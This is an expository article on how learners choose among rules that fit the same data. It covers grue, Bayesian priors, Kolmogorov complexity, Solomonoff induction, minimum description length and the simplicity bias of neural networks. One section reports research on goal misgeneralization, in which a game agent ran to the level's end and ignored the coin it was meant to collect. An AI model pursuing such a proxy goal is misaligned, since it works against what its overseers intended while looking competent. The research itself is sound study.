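# Which Rule Does a Model Learn When Several Fit Its Data?

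## Why examples never settle the rule

More than one rule fits the sequence 7, 11, 15, and these rules give different next numbers. Every learner that works from examples faces the same problem, because it has only finitely many of them. This is true of a child continuing a number pattern, of a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets from data), and of a language model, which is a neural network that continues text. A *rule* here is a function from inputs to outputs, or a way of continuing a sequence. Whatever makes a learner prefer one fitting rule to another is its *inductive bias*, and the best-known candidate is a preference for simple rules. How far that preference explains what learners do is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, for people as well as networks. The question matters in practice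 because a system that has learned an unintended rule can appear to work perfectly until it meets a case where the intended rule would have given a different answer.

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the sequence 7, 11, 15 as an example in a test of language models. One rule that fits it is 4x + 3, with x counting up from 1, which gives 4 + 3 = 7, 8 + 3 = 11, 12 + 3 = 15, and then 16 + 3 = 19. Another is "3x bitwise-OR 3", with x counting up from 2. Bitwise OR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. In four binary digits, 3 is 0011, so an OR with 3 turns the last two digits into 1s and leaves the others unchanged.

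| x | 3x | 3x in binary | after OR with 0011 | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

The OR rule therefore continues the sequence with 15, while the linear rule gives 19. The comparison is fair even though one rule starts at 1 and the other at 2, because someone who sees only the numbers can't know where the count began. Bartsch and colleagues also allow different starting points in their definition of ambiguity.

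The trick doesn't depend on exotic operations either. In a textbook discussion of Occam's razor, MacKay (2003) takes the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4" fits it and gives 15 next. Replacing each number x by −x^3/11 + 9x^2/11 + 23/11 also fits, but gives about −19.9. Most people find the cubic rule much less plausible, which is puzzling because it fits just as well.

When any rule is permitted, a very large number of rules can fit the same examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another number in that range. A learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Sixteen inputs remain, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit all three observations. For each number from 0 to 18, exactly 19^15 of these functions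 return that number when the input is 0. The function f(x) = x returns 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, returns 9. It also fits the observations, because the product is zero at each of the three observed inputs.

In general, if there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n − m) functions fit. For each unseen input, equally many of these functions give each possible output, so a learner that gave them all equal weight would do no better than chance. Examples can settle the rule if someone has already narrowed the set of candidate functions, which is itself an inductive bias. Bartsch and colleagues therefore call a sequence unambiguous only relative to a chosen set of functions.

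### Test data of the same kind

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest and check the trained model on the part held back. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but it cannot separate two rules that agree on the kind of data from which both parts come. Suppose a source supplies only the first three positions of the sequence, repeatedly and in random order. The linear rule and the OR rule both get every held-out case right, however many there are. They give different answers on the fourth position. Only an input on which two fitting rules give different answers, called a *distinguishing input*, can separate them.

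The term comes from program synthesis, the field that builds software to write programs automatically, often from examples of what they should do. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (2021) points out that if a data source yields only inputs on which two programs agree, no algorithm can tell which program produced the outputs, even when the data contain no errors. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, describes two remedies. A synthesizer can rank the consistent programs and take the simplest or likeliest, or it can find an input on which they differ and ask the user for the right output. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) analyses systems built around that kind of questioning. The learner proposes a program, an "oracle" (a checking tool, or sometimes a person) replies with a case that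 the program gets wrong, and the learner tries again. This process must end if the list of candidate programs is finite, but it may not if the list is infinite.

Machine learning rarely has such an oracle, so the learner takes whatever examples the corpus contains. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the consequences in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data like the training data. They trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records several times over, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights. The copies of each model performed about equally well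 on held-out data but differed on "stress tests", which use inputs designed to probe a model's inductive bias. This variation suggests that the training data did not push every model towards the same wrong rule, because then all the copies should have shown the same defect.

A stress test requires somebody to think of the rival rule first. Trying candidates until one passes does not get around this. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician who randomly draws functions that fit the training data until one also does well on the held-out set. That function gives the right answers on the training and held-out sets, but on every other input it is still no better than a random guess.

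### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

If we break the tie by choosing the simpler rule, the choice depends on how we write the rules. 4x + 3 looks simpler than a formula with a bitwise OR. But in binary, 4x always ends in 00, so adding 3 to it gives the same result as OR-ing it with 3. The linear rule can therefore be written as "4x OR 3", and its rival is "3x OR 3". These formulas differ in one digit and are the same length.

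The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour word. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the first emerald that someone examines after t. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition includes a date, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry sets out the reply that "green" would need a date too if a speaker's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. That speaker would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

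Goodman's own answer was that people project "entrenched" words, the ones they have long used for prediction, successfully or at least habitually. This describes what people do but gives little reason to think they are right. Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, argues that in ordinary circumstances some facts distinguish the regular description from the "grue-ified" one, and that an account of induction may use them. Goodman's argument then defeats only accounts that ignore such facts, such as those that merely count instances. Even if Norton is right, a learner still needs something beyond the list of past cases. "Pick the simpler rule" also remains incomplete until someone specifies a language in which to measure simplicity, and formal measures of simplicity depend on that choice too.

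### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a preference among rules with evidence. The *prior* of a rule is the probability that a learner gives it before seeing the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the rule is correct, and the *posterior* is the rule's probability once the data are in. For two rules A and B and data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

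The odds of one rule over another after seeing the data equal the prior odds times the ratio of the rules' likelihoods. If both rules are deterministic and fit the data perfectly, each gives the observed outputs a likelihood of 1. The ratio is then 1, so any preference between the rules comes entirely from the prior.

Suppose a learner considers three rules for the sequence. It gives the linear rule a prior of 0.60, the OR rule 0.03, and "the prime numbers from 7 upward" 0.37. All three begin 7, 11, so the first two numbers leave these probabilities unchanged. The third number is 15, which eliminates the prime rule because its third number would be 13. The learner divides the two remaining priors by their sum, 0.63, which gives the linear rule a posterior of about 0.952 and the OR rule about 0.048. Both probabilities have risen, but the odds between them are still 20 to 1. If the fourth number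 is also 15, the linear rule's likelihood falls to 0 and the OR rule's posterior rises to 1, despite its low prior. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) defines learning this way, as deleting the hypotheses that conflict with an observation and then rescaling the rest.

The likelihoods are equal, however, only if whoever picked the examples did so without regard to the rule. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) contrasts a "literal" synthesizer, which ranks consistent programs only by their priors, with a "pragmatic" one, which also accounts for users choosing examples that distinguish the program they want from others. A teacher with the OR rule in mind would probably have shown the fourth term, so if a teacher wrote the list, its stopping at 15 is some evidence for the linear rule. Data that nobody selected to teach a rule provide no such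 evidence.

Priors come largely from experience, but as a student objects in Simon DeDeo's classroom dialogue in Nautilus, a person who needs priors to choose between patterns cannot learn all of those priors in the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this by applying their counting argument to whole series of learning problems. They also give a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and survives the day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those inputs correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, the survival rate on day four is still no better than chance, so the survivors can do better only if some functions were more common than others from the start.

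### Strict and near underdetermination

The calculation above concerns *strict underdetermination*, in which two or more rules agree on every training example, so no number of examples changes the odds between them. Often one rule fits slightly better than its rival. This is *near underdetermination*, and the small advantage accumulates as examples are added. Suppose rules A and B disagree on one training example in a hundred, and the recorded label in those cases always follows A. To allow for errors, the learner gives 90% probability to the label a rule predicts and 10% to the alternative. Each disagreement then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9. Seven disagreements multiply them by 9^7, or about 4.8 million, so around 700 examples are enough to overturn a prior of a million to one against A.

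An ideal Bayesian would do this. A real network may stay with B for much longer if B is easier for it to learn, so the calculation shows only that the evidence is available.

The rule that fits the data better is also not always the one people wanted. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around the suspicious ones. The doctors who made those marks may have known things the photographs don't show. If so, the ink does improve prediction on the training data, and more photographs of the same kind would only strengthen the case for relying on it. But the marks would be missing in ordinary use, when the network is supposed to help judge which lesions are suspicious.

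### Where the choice arises

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so its inductive bias comes from its architecture and training procedure, including how the weights are initialized and how large a step each update takes. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, starts from weights that a large body of earlier data has already shaped. Muhlstein pictures this as a chain of learners, each using the previous one's posterior as its prior. A pretrained network may therefore easily learn a rule that a network trained from scratch would be unlikely to learn.

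Examples can also appear in a prompt, the text that a user gives to a language model. When a user asks the model to continue 7, 11, 15, its weights stay fixed and it has to work out a continuation while processing the text. Its answer may partly reflect how often arithmetic progressions and bitwise operations appeared in its training data. So a bias that researchers measure in small networks trained from scratch need not appear in a prompted language model, and vice versa.

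In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) takes actions, and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Here the ambiguity can extend to the agent's goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video-game levels in which the coin it was meant to collect was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

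"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so this is a case of strict underdetermination, and the misplaced coin is the input that distinguishes the two goals. Reaching the end was a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that did as well in training as the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the result. Langosco and colleagues think such failures could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. They argue that proxies are common in complex environments, so whether an agent learns one depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and its training algorithm. They expect the proxies an agent adopts to be easier to learn than the intended goal, sometimes because they rely on simpler features.

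## Description length as a measure of simplicity

The *description length* of a rule is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language. Once someone has chosen the language, they can calculate which rule is simpler. They can also combine simplicity and fit to the data in one sum, because both are measured in bits.

The most general choice is a programming language. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. For such a machine U, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

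K_U(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of flips can reproduce it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an example close to grue. After ten zeros, "zeros forever" and "ten zeros, then ones forever" fit the data equally well. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that switches to ones needs a counter and a test and takes six.

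Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior in 1964. Each program p gets the weight 2^−|p|, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for every bit. The weight of x is the sum over all the programs that output it:

m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over all programs p with U(p) = x

No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. A string gets more weight if its programs are shorter or if it has more of them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out a theorem that a string's total weight, m(x), is always within constant factors of 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length of its shortest program, so the shortest program largely determines the weight. For rules, this gives a prior of about 2^−L, where L is the rule's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a rule ten bits longer than its rival starts at odds of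 1 to 1,024.

*Solomonoff induction* is Bayesian learning with such a prior. The learner gives each possible next symbol the combined weight of the programs that fit the data so far and produce that symbol next. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that if some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. The learner therefore makes at most 50 mistakes on a sequence with a 50-bit program, however long the sequence is. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has produced no output so far ever will.

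### How much the language matters

The *invariance theorem* limits how far complexity can depend on the machine. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The theorem can be proved by putting an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V, in front of the shortest program for x on V. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts.

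*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the invariance theorem to the programming languages LISP and Python. The length of the shortest program for a string differs between the two languages by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. The constant may be large, but it becomes irrelevant once the strings are long enough.

A sequence of three numbers is not long enough. For example, the linear rule and the OR rule both fit 7, 11, 15. Suppose a written rule consists of the starting value of x, a colon, and a formula. Each symbol takes 5 bits, which allows 32 different symbols. All three languages in the table have the digits, x, +, × and ÷, where ÷ drops any remainder. One also has OR, and another has T, which triples a number and then ORs the result with 3.

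| Language | Linear rule | Symbols | OR rule | Symbols | Prior odds, linear to OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic and OR | 1: 4×x+3 | 7 | 2: 3×x OR 3 | 7 | 1 to 1 |
| arithmetic only | 1: 4×x+3 | 7 | 2: 3×x÷4×4+3 | 11 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| arithmetic and T | 1: 4×x+3 | 7 | 2: T x | 4 | 1 to 32,768 |

In the language with arithmetic only, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 4 again turns the last two binary digits into 0s. Adding 3 then turns them into 1s, which is exactly what OR with 3 does. This detour takes four more symbols, or 20 bits, so the prior odds go from even to about a million to one in favour of the linear rule. With T they favour the OR rule by more than 30,000 to one. Both rules fit 7, 11, 15, so the three numbers leave these odds unchanged. (The toy languages are too weak to be universal, but universal ones can differ in the same way.)

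Three numbers are hardly enough to justify a rule. The list "7,11,15" is seven symbols long, the same as the linear rule, so the rule becomes the shorter description only when the list has a fourth number.

In a long sequence, 20 bits matter much less. They raise the limit on Solomonoff induction's mistakes by 20, which is negligible over a million predictions. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the gap between the two complexities any size. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) notes, so we can't use it to determine in general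 how long a sequence must be for the difference to be negligible.

### Trading length against fit

The linear rule and the OR rule both fit the data perfectly. With real data a rule may be right only most of the time, and its errors should count against it. The *minimum description length* principle (MDL) handles this by adding two costs. In the two-part version that Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, sets out, the best rule is the one that minimizes

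L(rule) + L(data given rule)

The first term is the length of the rule in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to send the data to someone who already has the rule. If the rule gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code uses −log2 p bits for that label. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1.

This is Bayes' rule expressed in bits instead of probabilities. If a rule's prior is 2^−L(rule), the rule with the smallest total description length also has the largest product of prior and likelihood.

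Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part sum to predict when a learner should change rules. A rule's length is a fixed cost. The cost of the data grows with the number of examples N, at an average of b bits per example. Suppose a simple rule is shorter but fits less well than a complex one. Their totals are equal when

L_simple + N × b_simple = L_complex + N × b_complex

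Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (b_simple − b_complex)

The simple rule gives the shorter total below N*, and the complex rule does above it. In the earlier example of near underdetermination, odds of a million to one against rule A make it about 20 bits longer than rule B. Each disagreement adds log2 9, or 3.17, more bits to B's total than to A's. This averages 0.0317 bits per example, so N* is about 20 / 0.0317, or 630 examples.

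As another example, suppose a program has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. It can use the background, with a rule 100 bits long, or the bird's shape, with a rule 2,000 bits long (both lengths are invented). The shape rule is always right, so it needs no extra bits to encode the labels. The background rule is right with frequency a and assigns probability a to each of its answers, so it needs an average of −a log2 a − (1 − a) log2 (1 − a) extra bits per label.

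| How often the background rule is right | Its cost in bits per example | Examples needed before the shape rule overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | about 2,300 |
| 90% | 0.469 | about 4,100 |
| 99% | 0.0808 | about 23,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.0114 | about 167,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last row is a case of strict underdetermination. Both rules need the same number of bits per example, so the denominator of the formula is zero, and the total description with the shape rule stays 1,900 bits longer whether there are ten photographs or ten billion. Only inputs that distinguish the rules, such as photographs of waterbirds on land, can cause a switch. The row above shows that one such exception in a thousand is enough to make the crossover finite.

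It is still a long way off, because a few exceptions take few bits to record. One exception in 1,000 photographs adds 11.4 bits to the description under the background rule. Identifying the exception alone would take about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. A short rule with a list of exceptions gives the shorter total description until the exceptions add up to 1,900 bits.

More data does not always favour the intended rule, either. Marty and colleagues consider cues that reveal where an example came from, such as a watermark. A rule that exploits these cues may be longer than the intended rule but fit the training data better, so an MDL learner will adopt it given enough data. The learner may then fail on examples from somewhere new. In that case, the useful amount of data has an upper limit as well as a lower one. In their experiment on trained image classifiers, which a later section covers,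 the formula gave fairly good predictions of when the networks would change features.

### Length as speed of learning

To use the formula on a neural network, we need to measure how long a rule is for that network. *Prequential code length* does this without describing the network's weights. Counting the bits in the weights doesn't help much, because a large model has billions of bits whatever rule it has learned.

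Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain description length using a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the same starting network, training procedure and inputs, but only Alice has the labels. For each example, the network assigns a probability to every possible label. Alice sends the correct label using −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the network assigned to it, and both then train their copies of the network on that label. By the end, Bob has all the labels and the same trained network as Alice, without her having sent any weights.

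The table gives invented figures for a network that is trained on one set of examples to learn a colour rule, then trained from scratch on another set to learn a shape rule. Each probability is the one the network assigns to the correct label before it trains on that example.

| Example | Colour rule: probability | Bits | Shape rule: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
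| 2 | 0.80 | 0.322 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.152 | 0.60 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.80 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.90 | 0.152 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.95 | 0.074 |
| Total | | 1.696 | | 3.285 |

If the trained network gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, encoding all six labels takes only 0.444 bits. The rest of the total was used while the network was still learning, and Marty and colleagues take it as an estimate of the rule's length. This estimate is 1.25 bits for the colour rule and 2.84 bits for the shape rule. A real estimate needs many more examples, and researchers usually retrain the network only at intervals, because retraining after every example would take too long.

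By this measure, a rule is simple if this learner picks it up from few examples. The rule's description length depends on the starting weights, the training procedure and, to some extent, the order of the examples, so pretraining can shorten it. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already seen varied data needs fewer additional bits for a complex rule, and so reaches the crossover sooner.

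The codes can be very short. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) compressed the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 4.10 kilobits, or 2.1% of their uncompressed size. The network they used reached 99.5% accuracy on test images.

If "simple" means "quickly learned by this network", the claim that the network quickly learns simple rules is circular. The measure is informative when researchers estimate each rule's length separately and then predict which rule the network will learn when both fit the data. Marty and colleagues isolate each rule by shuffling every feature except one, so that the network can learn only the rule they want to measure.

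*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if training is deterministic, the expected cost of learning is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, even though Alice sends only labels. The code for the weights gives shorter descriptions to those that the training procedure is more likely to produce from the same inputs. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels closely, but not to memorize them so thoroughly that they could almost be identified from its weights. Across 540 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the measured cost of learning had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance.

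Whether memorized exceptions count as part of the rule depends on the definition. Yang, Shi and colleagues subtract the bits needed to send the training labels using the trained network, while Donoway and colleagues subtract the bits needed to send the same number of test labels. Suppose the labels are random yes-or-no answers, which take about one bit each to send. Once a network has memorized the training labels, sending them takes almost no bits, so the first measure is about one bit per label. The network still does no better than chance on test labels, so the second measure is near zero.

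### Whether any language is the right one

The toy languages showed that a change of vocabulary can reverse the order of two rules. Muhlstein proves that for any finite set of rules that fit the data, some universal language ranks them in any order you choose. This follows because any computable way of assigning descriptions to rules counts as a language, so someone can assign the shortest descriptions to the rules they prefer. Choosing the simplest language doesn't settle the ranking, because each universal language is the simplest by its own standard. Each needs an interpreter to imitate the others but not to run its own programs.

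One reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate, because, as Neth explains, learners who start from different Solomonoff priors eventually converge on the same predictions. This result applies to the exact priors, which no computer can use. Computable approximations do not always converge, so Neth argues that defenders cannot count on having both convergence and a method that someone could run.

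Convergence also requires inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs. A growing sequence eventually includes one, because two different continuations must differ somewhere, but a training set may never include one.

Another reply is that contrived languages don't deserve equal treatment. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* says that the constant in the invariance theorem is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine, but they concede that this does not solve the problem. We could instead require a machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points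 out that someone must then choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the choice of machine a big open question.

Naturalness seems a good enough reason to exclude the language with T. The other two languages in the table give odds that differ by a factor of a million, but naturalness is less useful for choosing between them, because arithmetic with OR is natural to a programmer and arithmetic without it is natural to most other people.

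Sterkenburg's objection goes further because it applies to the learner as well as to the rules. Any probability P corresponds to a code of length −log2 P, so any predictor that assigns probabilities favours whatever is short in some code. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable method, we can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The claim that a learner "prefers simple rules" is therefore empty unless we specify the description language independently of the learner's choices.

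Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes Solomonoff's method reliable. Suppose a learner combines many predictors and starts predictor i with weight w. Whatever the data, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log2 w bits. This bound holds for any positive weights, including weights that favour long programs. Eventual success depends on every candidate having some weight, while the preference for short programs affects which candidates the learner can match with little extra loss.

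These arguments don't rule out an empirical claim about a particular measure. For example, some evidence suggests that networks tend to compute functions whose outputs compress well with a standard file-compression method. Sterkenburg calls such findings interesting and possibly significant, but regards them as a starting point, because researchers still have to ask which kinds of data suit a preference for such functions.

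### From short rules to accurate predictions

Even if a learner prefers rules that are short in some ordinary language, we still need to explain why it should predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical proofs do not explain this, because they concern simple *classes* of models rather than simple individual models.

In those proofs, a class is simple if it has low capacity, which roughly means that its members cannot fit arbitrary labels. Performance on the training data is then a reliable guide to performance on new data of the same kind. The individual models can be arbitrarily complicated if the class is small enough. A class with a short formula can still have high capacity. For example, the class of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, but its capacity is infinite.

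Large networks do not meet the classical condition of low capacity. In a 2017 experiment, networks that classified photographs well also fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, which a low-capacity class could not do. When such networks predict well despite fitting their training data perfectly, this is called benign interpolation. Many researchers explain it by a preference for simple models among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that they know of no theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to accurate prediction in the way the classical theorems do for classes. Without one, they think, appealing to "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an accepted principle.

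There is, however, a standard theorem about rules of finite length, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a version of it. Fix a language in advance. Draw n examples independently from one source, label them with a true rule that has a finite description, and choose the shortest rule that fits. If that rule is L bits long, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

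(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

The proof starts with a rule whose error rate is above ε. Such a rule fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). If we set ε equal to the bound above, this probability is at most δ × 2^−L. The sum of 2^−L over all the rules in the language is at most 1, so the probability that at least one rule has an error rate above its bound and still fits all the examples is at most δ.

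With 10,000 examples and δ at 1%, the error rate is at most 0.74% for a 100-bit rule and 13.9% for a 2,000-bit rule.

This bound does connect the length of an individual rule to its accuracy, but it gives no special standing to rules that people would call simple. Someone could give 1,000 extremely complicated functions 10-bit names before seeing any data, and the bound would apply to each as a 10-bit rule. The proof works because at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, which makes it close to the classical argument about small classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss related bounds for compressed networks and observe that these are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code. Whether they are depends on the problem, so a narrower form of their objection still holds. There is reason to trust a short rule that fits a lot of data on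 more data of the same kind, but no theorem ensures that a short rule will fit.

The bound also does not extend to data from a different source. Yang, Li and colleagues illustrate this with recognizing strings that consist of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training set contains every binary string of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 are correct. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" makes no mistakes on this set and may well be shorter than a rule that counts digits. If it is shorter, an MDL learner will choose it and wrongly reject 000111.

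A shortcut here is a rule that fits the data and is shorter than the intended rule. The bound applies to shortcuts too, and is tighter for them because they are shorter.

Experiments by Yang, Li and colleagues suggest that the resulting failure can be sharp. They trained networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. One network was given the whole record of the calculation so far, and another was given only the current subproblem. Both were at least 99.6% accurate on calculations up to the longest length in training. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the network given only the current subproblem was still 99.3% accurate, but the accuracy of the network given the whole record fell to 24.5%. Lack of capacity does not seem to explain the difference, because the researchers prove that a network given the whole record can represent the correct rule with a description only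 modestly longer.

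## What networks with random weights compute

Researchers can test whether networks favour simple rules by studying them before training. They repeatedly give a network random weights and record the function it computes. They then count how often each function comes up and compare these frequencies with the functions' complexity scores from a standard compression method. The network has seen no data, so any bias must come from its architecture and the distribution of its weights.

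The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings usually give the same function. If far more settings give one function than another, random weights will produce the first function more often, even though the sampling doesn't explicitly favor simple functions.

We can work out the smallest case by hand. A single artificial neuron has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. We draw w1, w2 and b uniformly between −1 and 1. There are 16 functions from two binary inputs to a binary output, so each would have a probability of 6.25% if all were equally likely.

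| Function | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 27.1% |
| copy x1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4.2% |
| x1 OR x2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4.2% |
| x1 AND x2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.1% |
| exactly one of x1 and x2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0% |

"Always 1" also takes up 27.1% of the settings, so the two constant functions together take up more than half. AND and OR have equally long formulas, but AND comes up half as often, so even here the bias is not simply a preference for short formulas.

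### Sampling a hundred million networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a network that had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network could apparently compute almost any of them. When they trained it on 1,000 functions picked uniformly at random, it reproduced every one.

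The sampling experiment has four steps:

1. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Run the network on all 128 inputs and write down the outputs as a string of 128 bits.
3. Repeat this 100 million times and count how often each string appears.
4. Estimate the complexity of each string and plot it against the string's frequency.

Some of the functions came up repeatedly, many orders of magnitude more often than they would if all were equally likely, and these tended to be the simple ones. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than 1 in 10^22.

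No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers used a Lempel-Ziv estimate, a method related to ZIP compression. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier. The string 010101… splits into only three pieces (0, 1, and one long copy), while a string without a pattern splits into many more. The complexity score rises with the number of pieces.

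The frequencies fit a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and K(f) is its estimated complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on f. For this network Valle Pérez and colleagues used a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so ten extra units of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of about 14. The bound resembles Solomonoff's prior, and a theorem about that prior motivates it, though the researchers concede that the argument is not fully rigorous for computable estimates of complexity. Because the bound only limits how high P(f) can be, it prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are.

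The Lempel-Ziv score is somewhat suspect because listing the 128 inputs in a different order would change the string. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers measured each function by its shortest logical formula, which doesn't depend on the order.

They then trained the network on half of the inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with an "unbiased learner", which picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training half. When the target function was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer errors on unseen inputs. The advantage disappeared only for targets near the maximum complexity.

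### How strong the bias has to be

Even if each simple function is likelier than each complex one, a random network may still usually compute something complex, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to give a 120-bit function as a 20-bit one. Now suppose that the probability falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K). Between 20 and 120 bits the number of functions grows by a factor of 2^100, while the probability of each falls by only 2^80. A 120-bit function of some kind is then about a million times likelier than a 20-bit one. (These are true bits. The Lempel-Ziv score only approximates them, so the fitted 0.38 isn't comparable with the 0.8 here.)

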